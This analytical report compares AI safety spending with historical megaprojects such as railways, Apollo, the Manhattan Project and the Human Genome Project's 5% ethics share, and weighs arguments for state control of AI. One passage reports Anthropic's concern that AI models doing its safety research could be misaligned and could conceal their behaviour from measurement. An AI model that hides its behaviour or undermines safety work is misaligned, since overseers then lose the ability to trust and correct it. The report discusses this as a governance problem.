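Governments spend far less on AI safety than a single large laboratory does. Britain gave its AI safety institute, which tests models before and after release, an initial £100 million in 2023. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American equivalent in the 2024 fiscal year, about the price of two racks of advanced chips. The American body later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, one of the agencies the laboratories told about their work on encryption.

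Testing institutes with small budgets can still have influence, but they depend on companies for access to models, and they can't afford to reproduce a laboratory's largest experiments.

Charities fund much of the safety research done outside companies. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. Anthropic's founders could soon give far more. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. At the closing price on 20 November, those pledges are worth about $120 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide $1.2 billion a year, 30 times the $40 million Open Philanthropy offered.

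The founders have not promised to spend the money that way. Its value also depends on an AI company's share price, so researchers funded by it could have a conflict of interest when deciding whether to recommend slowing AI down.

### What counts as safety work

AI safety researchers study whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended, try to understand its internal workings, test whether it could help someone build a weapon, and design ways to catch it misbehaving. Many companies also count security against theft and filters against misuse as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the cost of that training, like the cost of a better railway brake, is hard to classify as either safety spending or product development.

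Ren and colleagues' *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety tests correlate closely with a model's general ability. A company could therefore improve those scores just by building a stronger model, and report the work as safety spending. The paper proposes counting only research that improves safety independently of general ability. This would give a cleaner measure, but it would exclude useful work, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes, which can make it safer in some ways.

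Other critics dispute the priorities. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Myers West focuses on harms she considers already present, including higher prices, job losses and more surveillance of workers. Given her priorities, little of the work on whether a future model might escape control would matter much. The share of spending that counts as safety therefore depends on which harms the person counting includes.

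Safety spending may also become a poorer guide to how much work people do. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. Anthropic also said it might become less able to measure its models' alignment as they get better at concealing their behaviour. If a company replaces a human safety researcher with thousands of AI agents, its spending on safety computing could rise sharply while the results become harder to trust.

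### Proposals for a minimum share

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists, proposed that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. For Anthropic, a third of research spending in the third quarter would have been $3.6 billion, ten times the estimated $360 million it spent on safety. A third of research computing would have been $2 billion, less than six times that estimate. A rule that did not specify whether the third applied to all research spending or only to computing would let companies choose the easier target.

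Supporters of a common minimum for safety investment argue that companies under competitive pressure will underinvest, because everyone benefits from safety while the company that slows down for it falls behind. A common minimum would reduce that disadvantage. OpenAI's experience suggests that a voluntary promise can fail even when it is public and includes a number.

One objection to a fixed share is that companies would relabel ordinary work as safety research, which is easy because the two can overlap. There may also be too few experienced safety researchers to use such large sums well, at least at first. A fixed share also ignores differences between companies. A company building dangerous systems might need to spend half its budget on safety to do so carefully, while one that makes translation software might need almost none. A rule that covered only some laboratories could give the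 others an advantage. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Anthropic has discussed reserving computing for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents, according to EconoTimes. Neither measure would cap the company's total computing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) instead propose capping research that makes models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that research from 66% of its computing to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. The company would still decide how much of the freed computing goes to safety research, which, unlike serving customers, brings in no revenue.

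Both kinds of rule need outsiders to check how the chips are used. Anthropic says computing is among the easiest parts of AI research to verify. Dean and Larsen would have companies log each job with its user, purpose and chip time, so that auditors could sort the jobs into categories. They think a basic version would not be robust enough, but extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, an audit could confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but it could not distinguish a safety share of 6% from zero.

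## Which measure best predicts control, safety spending and leverage

Peak GDP share, the measure most headlines use, predicts political control poorly. Governments directed the three smallest projects more closely than the two largest. GDP share predicts leverage better, probably because a project that takes several percent of GDP needs money from many outsiders. Safety spending figures are too patchy to test any measure properly, but the little evidence there is suggests that this spending depends less on a project's size than on publicity.

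In the table, the ranges in brackets cover published and corrected estimates of the GDP share, except the implausible 10–20% for American railroads. Budget share is the share of a government's outlays for public projects and of a company's outlays for private ones. A question mark marks a figure that is a rough estimate or uses a different base from the others. The ratings of control and leverage are judgements about the construction years, based on how often public bodies or outsiders changed what the builders did.

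| Project | Peak GDP share | Budget share | Capital spending | Public money | Political control | Safety share | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7.3% (6.6–7.3%) | Unknown | Nearly all | None | Medium | Unknown | Strong |
| American railroads | 5.5% (4.8–6.1%) | 25% of companies' outlays in 1890? | Nearly all | Some loans, land and guarantees | Weak | Unknown | Strong |
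| Manhattan Project | 0.4% (0.4–0.9%) | 1.0% of federal outlays | 73%? | All | Strong for the President, weak for Congress | 0.15–0.6%? | Weak |
| Interstates | 0.5% (0.1–2.0%) | 2.4% of federal outlays? | Nearly all | All | Strong | Unknown | Medium |
| Apollo | 0.5% (0.4–0.7%) | 2.7% of federal outlays | 7%? | All | Strong | 1.8%? | Weak |
| AI buildout | 1.3% (0.5–5%)? | 52% of Meta's outlays in late 2026 | Nearly all, but much of it short-lived | Tax breaks and small loans | Medium? | 0.2–6%? | Medium? |

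The usual totals for railways and AI leave out running costs, so "nearly all" in the capital column partly reflects what the accounts include.

### GDP share

Comparing the projects two at a time is one way to test a measure. If a larger GDP share brought more control, the project with the larger share would have the higher control rating in each pair. When the Manhattan Project is rated as strongly controlled, eleven pairs have different ratings, and the project with the larger share has the higher rating in only one of them, British railways over American railways. When it is rated as weakly controlled, because Congress knew so little about it, twelve pairs differ and the project with the larger share has the higher rating in five, slightly fewer than the six expected by chance.

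The reason is probably that GDP share partly reflects who paid. Governments funded the three projects that peaked at 0.5% of GDP or less, which usually gave them some control. Private investors funded the larger ones, and effective federal regulation of American railways came 35 years after spending peaked.

GDP share predicts leverage far better. It puts all twelve pairs with different ratings in the right order, although the interstates' share is larger than Apollo's and the Manhattan Project's by only a tenth of a percentage point or less. The British state of the 1840s could not have afforded the railways, and American railroad companies could not have built their lines without selling bonds in Europe. When lenders and shareholders stopped paying, construction slowed or stopped. But these outside investors mostly wanted profits, and British shareholders often pressed for more lines, so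 strong leverage didn't mean that anyone used it on behalf of passengers or workers.

### Budget share and the type of spending

Apollo and the interstates had similar budget shares, at 2.7% and 2.4% of federal outlays, but Apollo's funding was less secure. It competed for money every year, while a reserved fuel tax protected the highways. The Manhattan Project's low share may have weakened control by Congress, because its $0.9 billion was easy to hide in the 1944 budget of about $91 billion. In the 1940 budget, the last before the wartime build-up, the same sum would have been almost a tenth of federal spending.

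Budget share does not predict control well for the Pacific railroads. If the Treasury issued its $64.6 million of loans evenly over six years, each year's bonds equalled about 4% of the 1871 federal budget. That is more than Apollo's peak share, yet Congress had much less control over the railroads than over Apollo. The comparison is loose because the railroad companies eventually repaid the loans, unlike NASA's contractors, who did not have to return what they were paid.

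For private companies, the share of operating cash flow that goes to capital spending is a useful warning of dependence on outside funding. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow, while Microsoft had cash left over. If lenders stopped lending, Amazon's plans would therefore suffer sooner than Microsoft's, even though both companies' spending counts toward the same share of GDP.

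The split between capital and operating spending predicts how much of a project funders can stop by refusing to pay. Apollo ended once nobody requested another year's funding, while American railroads kept running trains after the 1873 crash. AI falls between them. If investors withdrew, builders would have to cancel new campuses quickly, but existing ones could keep working until their chips wore out or became uncompetitive, perhaps six years later. The split is little help in predicting who has the power to refuse, and it distinguishes the cases poorly because three very different projects consist almost entirely of long-lived assets.

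### Public money

Of the four measures, public financing best predicts control. It orders nine of the eleven pairs correctly if the Manhattan Project counts as strongly controlled. It fails on both pairs that compare the American railroads with another private project, because the railroads received more public aid than the other private projects but were controlled less.

The historian Richard White, interviewed in Thompson (2025), *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century*, argues that the Pacific railroad laws left the government with the risk and the companies with guaranteed profits. Congress wanted the companies to sell their land grants to settlers, but the companies used the land as collateral to borrow more. White also says the 1864 law doubled the subsidies because the original terms had not attracted enough money. A government that badly wants a project built and cannot easily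 replace the builder is in a weak position when the builder asks for better terms.

The score also drops to six out of twelve if control means control by Congress. Public money paid for the whole Manhattan Project, but members of Congress did not know they were funding it, so they could not use their power over spending to control it. Parliament paid for none of the British railways but rejected about half the railway bills that reached its committees.

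The Highway Trust Fund shows that the way a government pays also matters. Because a tax was reserved for roads, Congress no longer had a yearly chance to cut the programme in favour of something else. But the money still gave Washington influence over the states. Most states adopted motorcycle helmet laws when they risked losing construction funds, and many weakened or repealed them once Congress removed the penalty. The states received federal road money throughout, so the threat of losing some of it changed their behaviour, rather than the funding itself.

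### Renewal, permission and concentration

Annual renewal of funds explains some of what public financing does not. NASA had to justify Apollo every year to a Congress that knew what the money was for, and Congress used one funding bill to forbid a joint landing with the Soviets without its consent. The Manhattan Project also needed appropriations, but officials hid their purpose. Renewal seems to give funders control only when they know what they are funding. The same applies to private lenders, which is why regulators worry about the opacity of the private credit market that now funds data centres.

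Legal permission distinguishes British from American railways better than any financial measure. Both countries relied on private investors, spent several percent of GDP on railways and had lines that lost money. Parliament rejected some lines in the 1840s, but no American body did so until after 1920. Approving lines one at a time still gave Parliament little control over the total, since it authorised far more track than the companies could build. Local control over data centres has a similar weakness, because a town can refuse a site without affecting how many the country builds.

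People without money can also gain leverage when a project needs permission. Memphis residents stopped their section of I-40 with the help of a law protecting parks, while Nashville residents, who had no such law, failed to stop theirs.

Concentration is harder to judge. Belfield argues that governments could supervise the most advanced AI by watching five to ten very large companies and their few suppliers. In 1963 the government was almost the only customer of the early chipmakers, which helped it control them. But concentration gives power to whichever side is more concentrated, so American farmers with only one railroad nearby had little choice but to pay its rates. Princeton CITP points out that railroads could not see which crops earned the most. Cloud companies can see which AI applications their customers use most and then launch competing products, so those customers may have even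 less bargaining power than the farmers did.

Several recent rules use size directly. Belfield describes how the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order, later revoked by President Trump, applied extra scrutiny to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Size predicts regulation in those cases because it is the legal trigger. But the trigger is the size of a single training run, which can grow while the industry's share of GDP stays flat.

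### Safety spending and visible accidents

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both peaked at just under half a percent of GDP, but the available safety figures are 0.15–0.6% for the Manhattan Project and 1.8% for Apollo. Apollo's figure includes work to check that parts fitted together, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

Safety laws are easier to find than safety budgets, so their dates offer another test. If the size of an investment drove safety laws, they should cluster around the years of highest spending. Parliament created its railway inspectorate in 1840, seven years before British railway spending peaked. Congress regulated car design eight years after road spending peaked, and required automatic couplers on trains 22 years after railroad spending peaked. Of these measures, only Apollo's outside safety panel, set up by Congress in 1967, dates from near its project's spending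 peak.

Accidents explain the timing better, especially sudden ones whose cause was clear to the public. The number of deaths evidently mattered less than how many people noticed them at once. Britain made continuous brakes compulsory after the Armagh disaster, and Congress created the Apollo panel within a year of the fire that killed three astronauts. Coupling cars killed hundreds of American railroad workers a year, mostly one at a time, but Congress didn't act until two decades after Janney patented a safer coupler.

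Accidents are unreliable protection for the same reason. Residents near Hanford learned about its early releases of radioactive iodine only in 1986, so they could not demand changes while the releases were happening. California's requirement that AI developers report serious incidents might shorten such delays, but a harm that builds up slowly, or that nobody can trace to one company, could still go unanswered for years.

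### How the Human Genome Project got its 5%

The Human Genome Project is the best-documented example of a reserved share. This international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA ran from 1990 to 2003. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Energy Department paid for it and set aside money to study its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). This work included research on genetic discrimination, privacy and consent, so it only partly overlaps with safety spending.

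James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and the project's first director at NIH, made a surprise announcement at a press conference in October 1988 that part of the budget would go to research on ethical, legal and social implications. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that NIH started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991. It also reports that when Senator Al Gore learned at a 1989 hearing that the Energy Department had reserved nothing, he told an official that the department's decision would show whether people should take it seriously. The department then set aside 3%.

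Congress wrote the NIH share into law in 1993. U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* requires "not less than 5 percent" of the genome institute's money for this purpose. The director can spend less only by certifying to two congressional committees that too few proposals meet the required standard. From 2018 to 2021 the institute spent between 5.1% and 5.4%, so the minimum worked almost exactly as a target. The Energy Department ended its smaller programme after the first genome sequence was complete. NIH's programme continues, and in May 2026 NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026) proposed renewing its research grants with minor changes.

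The genome project was much smaller than the other six. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, NIH had spent just over $58 million on ELSI research and the Energy Department $18.2 million. At 5% and 3% of the agencies' genome budgets, those sums imply total genome spending of roughly $1.8 billion over ten years, or about 0.002% of GDP a year. Apollo's peak share of GDP was around two hundred times larger. If project size determined safety spending, the genome project should have had the lowest safety share, but its share was the best protected.

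Political risk explains the 5% for ethics research better than cost does. Boyer and McEwen recall in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that planners needed billions of dollars from Congress and that official studies had already raised ethical concerns. The history of eugenics, including forced sterilisation in the United States, made those concerns hard to dismiss. Watson later said of the ethics programme, "It kept us from being attacked", according to *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. The 5% does not seem to have come from an estimate of how much ethics research the project needed. Later programmes and proposals used similar shares. The Dutch government reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics budget in 2001, and *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (2025) proposes 5% for research on deliberately altering the climate.

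As with proposals for AI, it is unclear what the percentage is a share of. The institute reports its share against the money it gives to outside researchers, while the law refers to the sums appropriated for the institute's general purposes, which seems a broader base. *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026) gives the institute's 2026 budget as $663.2 million. Five percent of that is $33 million, but if outside research took 70% of the budget and were the base, the minimum would be only $23 million. The law also doesn't protect the total budget. The President's request for 2027 is $620 million, which would lower the minimum by about $2 million on the broader base.

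The guaranteed share did not make the programme independent. In 1996 Lori Andrews, who chaired its working group, resigned after the project's director, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned book on behavioural genetics. Andrews accused his institute of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins replied that the group's autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission. The rest of the group later resigned, and its successors had a narrower role. Troy Duster, the sociologist who temporarily replaced Andrews, mocked the size of the share, asking, "What about 50:50?"

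Critics on the other side thought even 5% was a waste of scientific money. Boyer and McEwen, who directed the programme from the 1990s, naturally judge it more kindly, but they give specific examples of its influence. In 1995 it emerged that most of the DNA for the reference sequence would come from one person. Ethicists warned about that person's privacy and family, and the project recruited more donors and wrote new consent rules, although this slowed the work. The programme's early research on genetic discrimination also informed a 2008 law against it. The ethics money therefore changed how scientists did the project, but the programme's original topics did not include whether the project deserved its funding.

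### Arguments from scale to state control

Some writers expect the size of AI spending to bring governments in. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, estimates what a national project could build. It defines such a project as one that the US government starts, that combines private companies' computing resources and that spends a similar share of GDP to the Manhattan Project or Apollo at their peaks. It puts the peak share at 0.4% for the Manhattan Project, equivalent to $122 billion a year now, and 0.8% for Apollo, equivalent to $244 billion. The Apollo figure covers all of NASA, and the programme's own peak share would give about $140 billion.

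Berg and Ho then convert the money into computing power. Spending $244 billion a year for three years, with a fifth going on things other than hardware and chips improving by 30% a year, would support a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ calculations. That is several thousand times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A separate estimate based on Nvidia's sales is 3 × 10²⁹. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and Berg and Ho think the government could secure that much by the end of 2027.

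Private spending has since overtaken their budget. Four companies will spend about $457 billion in the United States in 2026 if 70% of their planned investment stays there, nearly twice the $244 billion. A $244 billion government project would add less than companies already spend, so its main effect would come from pooling computing. Berg and Ho estimate that combining the country's computing would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. This would depend on legal powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first. Berg and Ho assume political support and don't predict that a project will happen, so their analysis shows what state control could achieve, but not that large spending would lead to it.

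Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts state control. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his 2024 series Situational Awareness, he forecast $1 trillion a year of AI investment by 2027, or 3% of GDP. He thought that by 2030 a single training cluster could cost more than $1 trillion and use over a fifth of American electricity, and might "take a national consortium". He compared AI investment with the Manhattan Project and Apollo at 0.4% of GDP, and with British railway investment that he put at about 40% of one year's GDP over 1841–1850. Odlyzko's yearly figures for 1844–1850 add up to 28%, so 40% looks high, but either figure undercuts any argument that huge projects end up in government hands, because the British railways stayed private for another century.

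Aschenbrenner argues for a takeover on other grounds. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that AI systems much smarter than humans would be decisive weapons, that private laboratories cannot keep them from foreign spies, and that no chief executive should command such power. He expects companies to merge "voluntarily" into a government-led effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as defence contractors. He compares the likely speed of this change to March 2020, when Congress appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks of the pandemic reaching the United States. He also thinks the Senate should confirm the project's leaders, since Congress knew too little about the first Manhattan Project.

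The Manhattan Project suggests that government control can come long before large spending. Aschenbrenner notes that the physicist Enrico Fermi initially received only $6,000 from the government. Officials committed to a full programme after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was possible, and then spent billions. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) argue more generally that governments will change their behaviour once researchers can see a clear path to human-level AI, because a crash programme could then greatly shorten the time needed to reach it.

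AI capability seems to explain events so far better than spending does. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have done better on computing and energy than on politics. The four largest builders may well spend $1 trillion in 2027, but the merged national laboratory he forecast does not exist, although his deadline has not passed. The NSA requested a pause after companies reported unexpected progress on problems that protect encryption, when spending had already been enormous for more than a year.

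A reply to Aschenbrenner, *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, argues that other technologies with great military value, such as electricity and computing, never came under one government project. The military can buy from an open industry and keep only the final weapon secret. Commenters answered that electricity had no bottleneck like uranium enrichment, whereas AI might need a $100 billion cluster that governments could find and control. Scale matters here because a high price limits the number of builders, but only while the price stays high. One commenter worried that a $3 billion training run might be enough, in which case more organisations could afford one than governments could supervise.

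Officials mostly use the comparison to call for action. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, and the Energy Department has repeatedly described AI in similar terms. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation to support a larger government role in protecting laboratories from espionage. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Army could again secure sites and organise supplies for scientists.

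None of these arguments depends on AI taking a particular share of GDP. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by Martin and Halina, describes calls for such a project when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was planning to spend $2 billion on AI over five years. That is $400 million a year, about one three-hundredth of what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would amount to in today's economy. The AI Now Institute objects that the comparison makes any limit on AI companies look unpatriotic, like blocking the bomb or the Moon landing. That is a fair warning about how companies could use the analogy, but a government project could also impose limits, as the Army did when it told its contractors how to handle radiation.

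### Six famous projects

Six cases are too few to settle which predictor is best. Testing four measures and four other candidates against three outcomes gives 24 possible relationships. A useless yes-or-no predictor would sort all six projects correctly by chance once in 64 tries. If the 24 tests were independent, the chance of at least one perfect result would be about 31%. The ratings may also be biased, because the rater already knows how large each project was.

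The Manhattan Project was secret, publicly funded and part of a war, and any of those facts could explain why outsiders had so little leverage. ZNetwork's *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* notes that secrecy also limited opposition from scientists inside the project who objected to the bomb. War influenced other cases too. Congress first backed the Pacific railroads during the Civil War, the federal government took over the railroads in the First World War, and Apollo was a contest with the Soviet Union.

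People choose these projects for comparison because they were large and mostly finished, which leaves out projects that governments stopped. The American supersonic airliner lost its funding in 1971, and Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant physics experiment in Texas, in 1993 after workers had dug miles of tunnel. Both projects depended on annual votes. Including them would probably strengthen the case that renewal predicts control, and show that a project can lose its funding even at a very small share of GDP.

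A better test would choose projects by a rule instead of by reputation. It could include every American and British investment programme since 1840 that exceeded, say, 0.05% of GDP in any year, including canals, electricity, telephones, nuclear power and cancelled schemes. Some researchers would record each year's refusals, imposed conditions and forced changes without seeing the spending figures. Others would calculate spending as a share of GDP, using the same definition of capital spending throughout. Researchers could then check whether spending usually rises before control does, which they cannot learn by comparing whole projects.

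Close comparisons would help to separate the causes. Railroads with and without federal land grants can be compared because they operated under the same courts. Hanford kept making plutonium after 1946, when Congress gained a committee to oversee it, so comparing its safety record before and after that year could show what legislative control changed. For AI, researchers could compare neighbouring counties with different rules on data centres and check whether developers of rejected projects gave up, changed their designs or built across the county line.
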